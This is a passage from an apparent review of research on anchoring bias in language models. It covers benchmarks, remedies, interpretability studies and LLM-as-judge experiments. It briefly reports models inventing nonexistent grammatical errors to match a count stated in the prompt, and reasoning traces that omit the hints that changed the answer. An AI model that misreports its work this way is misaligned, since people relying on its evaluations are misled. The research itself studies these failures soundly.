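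The researchers also chose their anchors differently from Jacowitz and Kahneman, who took theirs from the guesses of a calibration group. The SynAnchors anchors are between half and twice the true value, regardless of what the model would have guessed. If a model would otherwise have guessed 100 billion cubic metres for the avocados, both anchors should lower its answer and bring it closer to the truth. In that case, following the anchor is a sensible response to a clue, and the index measures how much the model relies on it.

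Huang and colleagues tested several remedies on two of the smaller models, with these results for the share of all questions anchored.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Instruction to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Relevant background fact | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Second attempt at the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Further training on unanchored answers | 33.3% | 37.0% |
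| Reasoning from independent criteria | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Telling the models to think carefully and giving them a second attempt both made the results slightly worse in both models. Supplying a background fact did not help Qwen and clearly hurt Llama, perhaps because such facts can contain numbers of their own, as in the researchers' example that Britain has about 27.8 million households. Further training appears to have helped very little, but the table understates any benefit because the researchers kept the old results for the questions they had trained on and merged them with the new results for the rest. Changing how the models select each word had little effect on the totals.

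In the most promising remedy, the model works out how it would judge the question without any reference value, then reasons from those criteria. This reduced the share of two-step questions with anchored answers from 38% to 19% in Llama and from 43% to 34% in Qwen. On the irrelevant-number questions, the share rose from 29% to 33% in Llama and from 35% to 50% in Qwen. The score for these questions counts a change in any direction, so the extra reasoning may just have made the answers more variable.

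### Questions with known answers

Anchors affect estimates, not known answers. Someone who knows that a week has seven days will not answer nine because 50 was mentioned. A test full of questions that a model can answer from recall will therefore make any model look resistant to anchors. Suppose two models move halfway to the anchor whenever they cannot recall the answer, and never otherwise. If the first can recall 10 of 50 answers and the second can recall 40, their average anchoring indices are 0.4 and 0.1. The second model looks four times as resistant only because it can recall more answers.

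This is a serious problem for claims that anchoring fades as models improve, because stronger models also know more. Checking whether answers are correct only partly solves it. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which models resisted anchors when they were confidently wrong, while models with low confidence followed anchors even when their own answers were accurate. It would be better to check whether a model's answers vary when there is no anchor.

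In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) screened for known answers before testing much newer models. The main test used 50 questions with verifiable answers, 30 from SynAnchors and 20 new. The anchors were the true value multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5. In one condition, Jhang described the anchor in the prompt as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the true value was higher or lower. In another, Jhang attributed the same number to a reliable reference source. Jhang planned the analysis in advance and published the plan.

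The quantities ranged widely in size, so Jhang calculated the index from logarithms, which measure proportional differences:

index = [ln(answer after high anchor) − ln(answer after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

If the truth is 120, the anchors are 180 and 80. Answers of 132 and 110 would give ln(1.2)/ln(2.25), or about 0.22.

For random anchors, the average index was small in OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.039 in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and 0.946 in Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model run with reasoning off. This means that Qwen3-8B's answers after the high anchor were typically more than twice its answers after the low one, even though the numbers were labeled random in the prompt. For gpt-oss-120b, the difference was about 3%.

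The small index for GPT-6.1 Sol is hard to interpret. In a trial with ten other questions, that model and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer too many correctly, so Jhang dropped the planned significance tests of anchoring for both. Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b passed this check, and neither showed a statistically significant pull towards the random anchors. Their results are better evidence of resistance, although a test with 50 questions could miss a small effect, and a model that passed the check may still have been able to answer quite a few of the questions.

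A model behaves sensibly if it follows a number attributed to a reliable source and ignores the same number from a random generator. The number was wrong by a factor of 1.5 in every case, but a model could tell that only if it knew the answer. Jhang found that the models did not respond uniformly to the two descriptions. Jhang's design is close to that of AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues, which also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and varies how they enter the prompt.

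Jhang also asked each model for five estimates with weights and took the weighted average. This reduced the index from 0.946 to 0.338 in Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.039 to 0.197 in gpt-oss-120b. This may be because a model that would have copied the anchor has to give other numbers too, while a model with a good first answer has to add worse ones. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it changed both the prompt and the calculation.

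Changing the response scale also had mixed effects. In an exploratory test with only four problems per condition, high and low anchors moved GPT-4o-mini's answers 3.27 percentage points apart on a scale from 0 to 100, and 0.87 points apart on a scale from 0 to 13. In a later, larger experiment with four other models and no anchors, scales ending at 13 or 15 increased the average error on probability problems by about 7 to 12 points. A scale that weakens the anchor may therefore make the answers less accurate overall.

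### A hundred answers from one model

We can learn something about people in general from 100 people's answers to a question, because each person draws on different memories. When one model answers the same prompt 100 times, every answer is drawn from the same set of probabilities. More runs measure those probabilities more precisely, but they do not show how the model would respond to a different question or wording. Shaki and colleagues describe this as having only one participant, and they varied the wording or content of the prompts in their experiments to address this.

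Repeated runs often give identical answers. Lou and Sun used a setting that makes answers fairly random, yet GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed almost no variation in 78 of 108 sets of 30 control runs. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (undated) describes a pricing test with 20 runs per anchor for each of five models. GPT-4o's index was about 0.13 and GPT-4.5's was about 0.06. The other three models gave the same price every time, whatever the anchor, so each model's 40 runs contain no more information than one run per anchor would have.

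Significance tests can be misleading with such data. On one of Lou and Sun's questions, GPT-4's answers moved by only about a tenth of the gap between the hints, but the reported p-value was zero because the answers hardly varied. That p-value shows that the difference would appear again in another 30 runs of the same prompts, not that GPT-4 is generally prone to anchoring. Huang and colleagues removed the highest and lowest 15% of answers before their significance tests, which made small differences look even more certain, although their minimum index of 0.4 excludes the smallest shifts. It is safer to treat each question as one observation, as Jhang did when calculating the uncertainty of the averages.

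In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) tested six small open models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. The study calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% and took the weighted mean, rather than using repeated runs. The difference between the means after high and low anchors is therefore exact for that model and prompt. This method can detect shifts too small to change the most likely answer, which was the only answer that Shaki and colleagues recorded. Most shifts were towards the anchor, but their size varied considerably between models.

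Valencia-Clavijo also took precautions in case models had memorised the original experiments. The question about African countries in the United Nations appears in many textbooks, often with people's answers. A model might imitate those answers, or it might recognise the trick and give the correct percentage. The study kept this question as a check but left it out of the totals. The other questions were about groups such as Asian or French-speaking countries, and some used new pairs of anchors with the same gap of 55 points. These changes make exact recall less likely, though a model could still recognise the pattern.

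*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) compares answers to a plain question with answers to a prompt that first asks the model for a comparison with a number. Any added text can change a model's answer, so a difference between the two sets of answers is not necessarily due to anchoring. Two prompts that are identical except for a high or low number provide a cleaner test. The study also collects answers on an 11-point percentage scale, which would hide a shift from 42% to 44%.

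*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much choices of design and analysis can affect the result. The experiment combined nine models, five questions, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, three system prompts (the standing instructions to the model) and two rules for outliers. This gave 2,430 defensible versions of the same test. The anchoring index ranged from below zero to above 1. By choosing which versions to report, a researcher could show human-like anchoring in three different models, or none at all.

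The range exaggerates the problem somewhat, because each version used a single question. Human results also vary from question to question, and nobody would expect an incidental number to have the same effect as an explicit comparison. Vaccaro offers the experiment as an illustration and takes no position on whether models are prone to anchoring. Still, the experiment shows that a figure for one model on a handful of questions is nearly useless without the exact prompt, and that researchers should choose all the versions in advance and report the results for each.

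### Where models behave like people

Human-like anchoring appears most clearly in models up to the level of GPT-4o, when the prompt asks for an explicit comparison and the model does not know the answer. Under these conditions, the average shifts are often about as large as in people, even after allowing for the generous scoring in SynAnchors. The larger models tested in SynAnchors also responded much less to irrelevant numbers than to explicit comparisons, as people do.

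The models with the strongest and weakest anchoring don't closely resemble people. Qwen3-8B's estimates followed random numbers almost completely, much more than people's typically do, while gpt-oss-120b's hardly moved when it was asked for a single estimate. Reasoning may account for part of this difference, since Qwen3-8B ran without it, and Jhang cites a study of simulated price negotiations in which reasoning models were less anchored. But the models also differ in size, training and knowledge, and no experiment here separates these factors within the same model.

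The results on unfamiliar questions are more relevant to judges than a strong model's average over questions it can mostly answer. A judge cannot have memorised the correct score for a newly written essay the way it might have memorised the height of the Eiffel Tower.

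## Why an anchor moves a model's answer

Suppose a model answers 50 without an anchor, 35 on average after an anchor of 20, and 65 on average after an anchor of 80. The anchoring index is 30/60 = 0.5, but at least three processes could have produced it. The model might copy the anchor in half of its runs and answer 50 in the rest. It might treat the anchor as evidence and give it the same weight as its own estimate in every run. Or it might start from the anchor, move halfway towards 50 and stop. If the model copies the anchor, the number has to come out of the prompt, but if it treats the anchor as evidence, stating where the number came from might be enough.

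Psychologists have to infer such processes from people's answers and response times. With an open model, researchers can also measure the probability of each possible answer, or change the internal calculations and see how the answer changes.

### Confidence before the anchor

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested whether a model's confidence before it sees an anchor predicts how far the anchor moves its answer. They used three models each from the Llama and Qwen families, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The three were a base model trained only to continue text, an instruction-tuned version trained further to follow requests, and a distilled version trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

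The 50 questions came from the Open Anchoring Quest dataset of experiments on people. One question was how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. The anchored prompts began with an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine that had stopped on 64 or 79, and the control prompt omitted it. Owusu and Feldman calculated the probability of each of nine fixed candidate answers, which for Gandhi ran from 64 to 79, instead of having the models write an answer.

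They measured the shift as total variation distance, which adds up the changes in probability across all candidates, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halves the total:

distance = ½ × Σ |probability with anchor − probability without anchor|

Suppose the only candidates are 70, 75 and 80. Their probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 without an anchor, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 after an anchor of 80. The changes are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so the distance is half their sum, 0.2, which means a fifth of the probability has moved to a different answer. The distance would also be 0.2 if the same amount had moved from 75 to 70, away from the anchor.

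Owusu and Feldman defined confidence as the highest probability the model gave to any candidate when there was no anchor. When confidence was one standard deviation higher, the distance was about 0.04 lower. Once they accounted for confidence, accuracy (how close the average answer was to the truth) made no detectable difference. The main results also held on a larger set of 99 questions.

Some of this link between a model's confidence and an anchor's effect follows from how probabilities work. Suppose an anchor doubles the odds of one answer. If that answer started with a probability of 1/3, it rises by 0.17 to 1/2. If the model was confident of another answer and gave this one only 0.05, it rises by less than 0.05, to just under 0.10. The same change in odds moves less probability when the model starts out sure, whether or not it is right. Under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating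 beliefs, a given piece of evidence likewise shifts a firm belief less than a weak one. So confidence helps predict which answers an anchor will move, but the link would appear whether the model copied the anchor or weighed it as evidence.

Owusu and Feldman compare their result with Jacowitz and Kahneman's finding that anchors affect people more when they are uncertain. The results are similar, but all four explanations of human anchoring imply that finding, so the similarity cannot show that people and models share a mechanism. Human studies, including Wilson and colleagues', also often compare people who know more with people who know less, and those who know more are usually more confident. The experiment on models separated knowledge from confidence, and only confidence affected anchoring.

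High anchors moved the models more than low ones, especially at medium confidence. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, 86% of high anchors raised the average answer, but only 50% of low anchors reduced it, which is no better than chance. Since the control prompt had no slot-machine sentence, part of the difference between the anchored and control answers may come from adding any sentence to the prompt, rather than from anchoring. The same doubt applies to judges, whose scores sometimes change because an earlier score is present, whatever its size.

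### Where in the network the anchor acts

A language model processes a prompt in layers. At each layer every token has an activation, a list of numbers that the layer updates. Attention components move information between tokens, and feed-forward components transform the information at each token. Activation patching tests which activations the answer depends on. Huang and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, in three steps:

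1. Run the model on the full prompt and save all the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to selected tokens, such as the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question. This changes the probabilities of the answers.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one saved activation, for one token at one layer.

If restoring the anchor's activation at layer 5 brings the probabilities most of the way back to their original values, the model was using information in that activation. If the probabilities don't change, the model either wasn't using that information or also had it elsewhere.

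Huang and colleagues tried this on ten questions where the model had shown anchoring. Putting back the anchor or the words "higher" and "lower" helped only before the middle layers. Even there, these tokens did not clearly matter more than the subject of the final question. The model's own first answer, "Higher" or "Lower", had hardly any influence. They conclude that anchoring is shallow and happens mainly in the early layers, where the model combines neighbouring tokens into larger units of meaning.

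That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Once attention has passed information from the anchor to later tokens, restoring the anchor's own activation may have no effect, even if that information still shapes the answer. The experiment therefore shows that information about the number moves to other tokens early on, but the model may still settle its estimate much later. The noise also disrupted the subject of the question, so the test measures how much the model needs each token to answer at all, rather than how strongly the anchor shifts the answer.

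*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, a June 2026 study by Owusu, Feldman and Sarah Wiegreffe, isolates the anchor's effect better. The researchers turned 100 anchoring questions into multiple-choice questions with nine lettered options. Their control prompts kept the slot-machine sentence but replaced the number with X's of the same length in tokens. They measured the gap between the model's raw scores for the correct option and for the option equal to the anchor. A gap of 3 means the correct option is about 20 times as likely as the anchor's option (e³ ≈ 20). If the anchor reduces the gap to 1, the correct option is only 2.7 times as likely.

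The anchor narrowed this gap in all four models (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), and high anchors narrowed it roughly twice as much as low ones. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the average answer fell by 14% of the range of options after low anchors and rose by 20% after high ones. The options spanned the distance between the two anchors, so these shifts correspond to an anchoring index of roughly 0.34. This is close to the human result with the wheel of fortune, even though the prompt did not ask for a comparison. The index for the instruction-tuned Llama model is only about 0.09. Low anchors moved that model's average answer more than high ones did, so whether high anchors have the stronger effect depends partly on the measure.

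To find the pathways, the researchers treated each model as a network of components joined by connections and estimated how much each connection contributed to the change in the gap. They kept the top-ranked connections as they were in the control run, replaced everything else with activations from the anchored run, and measured how much of the change this undid. Selecting connections worked much better than selecting whole components, which suggests that the effect depends on how components pass information to each other.

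Within each model, low and high anchors used largely the same pathways. They shared about two thirds of the top 5% of connections, and connections selected with low anchors worked almost as well for high anchors. The depth of the pathways was also nearly identical for low and high anchors, but differed between model families. The important connections started mostly in the earlier layers in Llama, and in the middle and later layers in Qwen. Huang and colleagues' early-layer result came from a Llama model, so it may not hold for other models.

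Instruction tuning left the depth about the same but changed which connections mattered most. For low anchors in the base Qwen model, the top 5% of connections identified in that model undid 92% of the change, while the top 5% from the instruction-tuned version undid only 29%. A developer who found a way to block the effect in one version would have to retest it after further training.

The circuit study shows which routes the anchor's influence takes, but not what the components along them compute. The same route could carry a number to be copied or weighed against other evidence.

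### How much each part of the prompt contributes

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of a prompt contributes to the probability of an answer. *CBEval* (2024) applied one such method to single tokens. In a prompt where the model's preferred answer was 800, the anchor, 750, had the second-largest influence on that choice. This shows that the anchor mattered, but it doesn't distinguish between explanations of why.

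In November 2025, Valencia-Clavijo divided prompts into four parts: an opening scene, a comparison, the final question and the anchor. Valencia-Clavijo then calculated the log-probability of every answer from 0% to 100% for each of the 16 combinations made by keeping or dropping parts. The anchor's contribution to a given answer is its Banzhaf value, the average change in log-probability from adding the anchor to each of the eight combinations without it. An increase of 0.69 makes an answer about twice as likely.

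The shares need not add up to the total change. Suppose a prompt has three parts, and the log-probability of an answer rises by 3 only when all of them are present. Adding any one part makes a difference only when the other two are both present, which is one of their four possible combinations, so its share is 3/4. The shares add up to 2.25, while the total change is 3.

In Gemma-2B, higher anchors raised both the estimates and the anchor's average share. In GPT-Neo-125M, they often raised the estimates but lowered the share. The two can change independently because the study averaged each share over all 101 answers. An anchor that made every percentage twice as likely would raise the average share without changing the estimate, which depends only on the answers' relative likelihoods. The estimate could also change a lot while the average share stayed the same, if an anchor made high percentages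 more likely and low ones less likely. Comparing the shares of individual answers by their distance from the anchor would give better evidence of a pull toward it.

### The human explanations applied to models

If models started from the anchor and adjusted step by step, more reasoning should weaken the effect. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models a set of decision problems, five of them about anchoring, and measured how many reasoning tokens they produced. Anchors moved the answers by 16% of the response scale on average, and this shift did not reliably shrink as the reasoning got longer. However, GPT-5.1 never averaged more than about 225 tokens on a problem, and a test with only five anchoring problems could easily miss a moderate decline. Some of the shift may also come from the added text rather than the anchor itself, since the problems came from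 *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. Still, these results do not support the adjustment explanation.

Owusu and Feldman suggest that their result may reflect a trade-off between uncertainty and computation, as in the theory that human anchoring is a rational way to save effort. But the models in their experiment could not save computation, because they wrote no reasoning and each token went through the same layers however unsure the model was. A model that can vary how long it reasons could do so, but Kraishan's results show no sign of this.

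Huang and colleagues see a partial analogy with selective recall, because the words "higher" and "lower" influenced the answer. This is weak support, because none of the experiments on activations looked for the recalled facts that the theory depends on, and the slot-machine sentence changed models' answers without any comparison. A version of Strack and Mussweiler's Brandenburg Gate experiment would be a better test. If an anchor for the gate's height affected a model's estimates of height and width equally, selective recall would be an unlikely explanation.

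Researchers could test for scale distortion by training a small program to read the object's size from the model's activations. If an anchor changed the answer but not that reading, it would have affected only how the model converts the size into a number. The later pathways in Qwen fit this theory better than the earlier ones in Llama, but a pathway's depth alone is poor evidence of what it does.

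### Copying or weighing evidence

The next table shows how three measurements could separate the processes that an anchoring index lumps together.

| Measurement | Copying | Weighing as evidence | Step-by-step adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of repeated answers | One cluster at the anchor, another at the usual answer | One cluster in between | One cluster in between |
| Prompt describes the number as random | Same pull | Little or no pull | Same pull if the model still starts from it |
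| More reasoning | No particular change | No particular change | Less pull |

Researchers need the whole distribution of answers for the first measurement. Copying the anchor should raise the probability of that exact value, while weighing it as evidence should also raise the probability of nearby values. Total variation distance and the average answer hide this difference because each combines all the candidate answers into one number.

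Counting exact repetitions of an anchor can understate its influence. In one of Jhang's experiments, four models solved probability problems that contained percentages. On a scale from 0 to 100, 31% of responses repeated a number from the problem, compared with about 1% on a scale from 0 to 13. But after conversion to percentages, the answers were close to one of the problem's numbers about as often on both scales. The smaller scale made exact repetition harder but didn't clearly reduce the models' reliance on those numbers.

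Jhang's comparison of random numbers with numbers from a reliable source provides the second measurement. Subtracting the index for random numbers from the index for reliable ones shows how much the model takes the source into account.

An index near 1 can have causes other than copying. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports a median index of 0 for general-knowledge questions and 0.90 to 1.01 for questions about invented quantities. The anchor was the only information about those quantities, so returning it may have been the best available answer. On 3 to 4% of the invented questions, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher, which simple copying cannot explain. The study had no questions on which the model had partial knowledge. People typically make partial adjustments on such questions, and the three processes would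 be easiest to tell apart there.

Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The anchor's effect then fell slightly on all five questions, by about a tenth on average, though this could be chance (p = 0.057). If the models were simply copying the anchor, repeating it should have strengthened the effect.

The cause probably varies with the model and the prompt. Copying plausibly explains why Qwen3-8B followed numbers even when the prompt described them as random. GPT-4's reliance on expert forecasts in Lou and Sun's experiment looks more like giving evidence too much weight. Of these explanations, step-by-step adjustment has the least support.

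Reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before its answer, can help explain the answer when they contain arithmetic that researchers can check. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), models received the counts behind a rate and then new observations. In 94 to 99% of each model's traces, the model added the old and new counts and calculated a single proportion. With this method, an old record of 12 successes in 16 attempts (75%) followed by 4 in 16 gives 16/32, or 50%. If the old record is 48 in 64, also 75%, the same new results give 52/80, or 65%. Researchers can therefore change the size of the old record and check whether the answer changes as the written method implies. When the prompt gave only a rate and its source, the three models made different assumptions about how much to trust the rate.

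Mentions of the anchor in a model's reasoning are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's traces mentioned the anchor less often on questions where it had little effect, and they infer that other information had diluted its influence. But a model that knows little about a question may mention the anchor more, and its lack of knowledge would make the anchor more effective anyway. A model may also be influenced by an anchor it doesn't mention. Kraishan cites research in which reasoning models usually didn't mention the hints that had changed their answers. A more direct test would be to change the anchor in the written reasoning, let the model continue, and see whether the final answer changes accordingly.

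## Earlier scores and other numbers in a judge's prompt

Since a judge cannot recall the right score for a new text, any number in its prompt might affect the result. In a revision loop, a judge scores a model's text, the model revises it, and the judge scores the new version, often with the old score still in the prompt. Some prompts include a reference answer with its score, and a proofreading prompt may state how many errors to expect. A judge that scores several qualities in one reply has already written the earlier sub-scores when it reaches the last. A picture can have a number printed on it. Some numbers represent people's opinions. For example, in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added the note "92% of reviewers found this helpful" to some answers.

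### A low score from an earlier attempt

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested the revision loop on eight judges. They had GPT-5.2 write one answer to each of 20 tasks, five each in summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions. They asked for competent but unexceptional work and replaced any answer that was uniformly excellent or poor. The judges then scored these 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a cut-off of 4 for acceptance, under three versions of the prompt:

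1. The plain prompt contained the task, the answer and the rubric.
2. The revision prompt added that the answer was a revision.
3. The anchored prompt added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and an earlier score.

The earlier score was a random number from 0 to just under 4, always below the cut-off because an accepted text would not come back for revision. The researchers made 100 calls for each combination of judge, text, prompt and temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). They used four temperatures and made 192,000 calls in total, and 185,271 of these returned a usable score. The table compares the anchored prompt with the plain one.

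| Judge | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
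| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw a low earlier score, though for two the interval barely excludes zero. The intervals treat the 20 texts, not the thousands of calls, as the sample. Claude's wide interval means its drop varied widely from text to text. Acceptance depends on how many texts score near the cut-off, so it doesn't track the mean closely. Gemma's mean fell by only 0.07, but it lost more acceptances than DeepSeek-R1, whose mean fell by 0.27.

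The drop was about 0.3 points in creative writing, factual answers and summaries, but only 0.05 in code review. Temperature made little difference. Some judges had scored the texts near 5, which left more room to fall than to rise, so Kapetanovic and colleagues checked the cases where the plain score averaged between 3 and 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of those 60 combinations of judge and text, by 0.23 on average, so lack of room to rise cannot fully explain the drop.

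### Whether the size of the earlier score matters

A judge that starts from an earlier score and adjusts too little should give a lower score after seeing 1.0 than after seeing 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-4.1's token probabilities on one creative-writing text. The average score was 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 with the revision prompt and 4.36 with the anchored prompt. The probability that the score began with the digit 4 rose from 0.07 to almost 1, and it was practically the same for earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. The judge therefore seems to mark the text down because the prompt indicates that it failed before, rather than adjusting from the earlier score.

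However, the probe covered only the first digit, so it could have missed differences of several tenths. Scores of 4.2 and 4.6 both begin with 4, and an average of 4.36 means that GPT-4.1 was using decimals. But when the same judge scored a summary in another test, each additional point in the earlier score raised the new score by 0.27, which corresponds to an anchoring index of about 0.27.

The overall drop on that summary fits the same proportion. The plain score was 4.245, and the four earlier scores averaged 2.475, which is 1.77 lower. A judge that moved 0.27 of the way would lose 0.47 points, and GPT-4.1 lost 0.43. Its scoring resembles ordinary anchoring on the summary and a switch on the creative-writing text, but two texts are too few to say which is typical. Among three Llama models tested on the creative-writing text, the smallest showed a weak version of the switch and the other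 two hardly changed.

The design makes it hard to say how much of the effect comes from the earlier score itself. The anchored prompt also added an attempt number and changed the layout, and Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that separating the effects of these changes would take a matching prompt with an irrelevant number. The earlier scores were also always low, so a judge that moves towards any number and a judge that penalises any failed text would both have given lower scores. Showing an earlier score of 4.9 for a text that the judge would otherwise give 4.2 could tell them apart, because only the first judge should raise its score. However, high scores may affect judges less than low ones. Xu and colleagues tested seven kinds of irrelevant cue, including reviewers' opinions, and describe large penalties for unfavourable cues and a narrower range of effects for favourable ones.

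### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two instructions on GPT-4.1 with the same summary. One was to analyse each criterion separately before scoring. The other was to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes, which were there only for tracking.

| Instruction | Plain score | Score after an earlier score | Change | Effect of one more point in the earlier score |
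|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | +0.27 |
| Analyse step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | +0.51 |
| Disregard earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

With the warning, the size of the earlier score no longer mattered, but the total drop was as large as before. A researcher who compared only high and low anchors would have concluded that the warning worked. Step-by-step analysis strengthened both effects. Both instructions also raised the score when the prompt contained no earlier score, so some of the change is unrelated to anchoring.

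The warning worked better in a second experiment, which used labels instead of scores. The data came from a system that checks messaging campaigns and labels each one as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier based on Llama-3-8B had labelled 441 samples, 219 correctly and 222 incorrectly according to human labels.

GPT-4.1 relabelled the 222 cases that the classifier had got wrong. It chose the right label for 21.6% of them with the plain prompt and 11.3% when it saw the classifier's wrong label. Telling it only that this was a revision made no real difference (23.0%), so the loss came from the label or the attempt number shown with it. For the other 219 cases, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a random wrong label. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it switched to the label shown in 17 of the 167 cases it had previously got right.

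With the warning, GPT-4.1's accuracy on those 219 cases was 74.4% whether or not it saw a wrong label, although the uncertainty allows for a change of about five points either way. On the 222 cases that the classifier had got wrong, the warning did not fully remove the label's effect, and accuracy was 29.7% without the old label and 22.5% with it. Step-by-step reasoning did not clearly help, since accuracy on the 219 cases still fell from 68.0% to 62.6% when the judge saw a wrong label.

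In Lou and Sun's earlier tests on factual estimates, telling a model to ignore a number also didn't reliably work. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), a study of a system that monitors cryptocurrency transactions, cites those failures as the reason for changing the system's structure instead of the wording of its prompts. The obvious structural change is to leave out the earlier score, as Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend where the workflow allows it.

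### The score on a reference answer

Li and colleagues were using a judge to evaluate a financial advice assistant when they noticed that adding one example of an answer worth 4 changed the scores of unrelated answers. This accidental finding led them to study scoring bias by testing five judges with no reference answer and with references worth 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.

DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B tended to give scores close to the reference's score when it was between 1 and 4, but not when it was 5. With a reference worth 5, the judges' scores also agreed best or nearly best with human scores, so Li and colleagues recommend using only full-mark references.

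The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the reference's score, because the reference text changed with it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote the weaker references to match each level of the rubric, so a reference scored 2 was also a poor answer. Testing the same text with a score of 2 and then a score of 4 would isolate the score's effect. A reference scored 2 also legitimately shows the judge what a 2 looks like. But a judge that used this information well would score a better answer above 2, so scores that cluster around the reference's score suggest that the judge is using it badly.

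Li and colleagues also changed parts of the prompt that contain no information about the answer's quality. They listed the rubric from 5 down to 1 or in random order, and replaced the scores 1 to 5 with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals. The table gives the percentage of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers. The last column is for a full-mark reference.

| Judge | Rubric from 5 to 1 | Rubric in random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference worth 5 |
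|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24 | 23 | 18 | 17 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 31 | 20 | 20 | 39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29 | 26 | 25 | 29 | 38 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31 | 28 | 25 | 22 | 35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46 | 35 | 31 | 33 | 36 |

Most of the changes behind these percentages were small. When the rubric ran from 5 to 1, the GPT-4o scores that changed moved by 1.2 points on average. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was 0.57 with the usual prompt and stayed between 0.56 and 0.59 after the changes to the rubric and labels. The correlation was highest with the random order, which Li and colleagues advise against because it made most judges less accurate. Some scores might also have changed if the researchers had rerun the original prompt, but they don't give a figure for that.

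Reversing the rubric alone changes about a quarter or more of a judge's scores. As with the irrelevant numbers in SynAnchors, changed answers are therefore evidence of anchoring only if they moved towards the number.

### A stated number of errors

*Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) used 123 four-sentence passages from essays by learners of English, each with three to seven grammatical errors. In one prompt, the stated number of errors was two too high, and in another it was two too low. Each model had to list the errors and give a total.

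The two stated counts were four apart. The totals from GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved by 3.3 to 3.7 errors, which gives anchoring indices between 0.82 and 0.94. These models repeated the higher count exactly in 93 to 100% of cases. The totals from two Gemini models moved by only about 0.2 errors, but these models also reported two or three errors too few regardless of the count in the prompt, so Yang doesn't treat the small shift as a sign of resistance to anchoring.

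Models sometimes changed their lists of errors to match the total stated in the prompt. In a passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only "theirselves" when the prompt gave no count. When the prompt gave a count of six, it listed that error and five false ones, including four complaints about nonexistent spaces. In another passage with four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 listed eleven errors when the prompt gave no count and two when the prompt gave a count of two.

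A stated count can also make a model look better than it is. If an evaluation checks only the total, a model that lists four false errors in a passage with four real ones gets full marks. Yang asked the models to correct 83 of the passages and compared a count-based score with a score for the corrections themselves, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Stating the true count raised the count-based score by 0.22 on average and the correction score by only 0.04.

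Surprisingly, in all six models, the reported errors matched the real ones better when the prompt gave a falsely low error count than when it gave no count. The low count probably led the models to leave out doubtful cases. GPT-5.4 normally listed about seven errors too many, and Yang's measure penalises false reports more than missed errors.

This effect may not be anchoring. The prompt stated the count as a fact and then asked for all the errors, so a model that reported exactly that many could have been following instructions. Yang says the experiment cannot separate anchoring from instruction following or from imitating the number in the prompt. The count is a problem under any of these explanations for a developer who wants to know how well a model finds errors.

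### Sub-scores in the same reply

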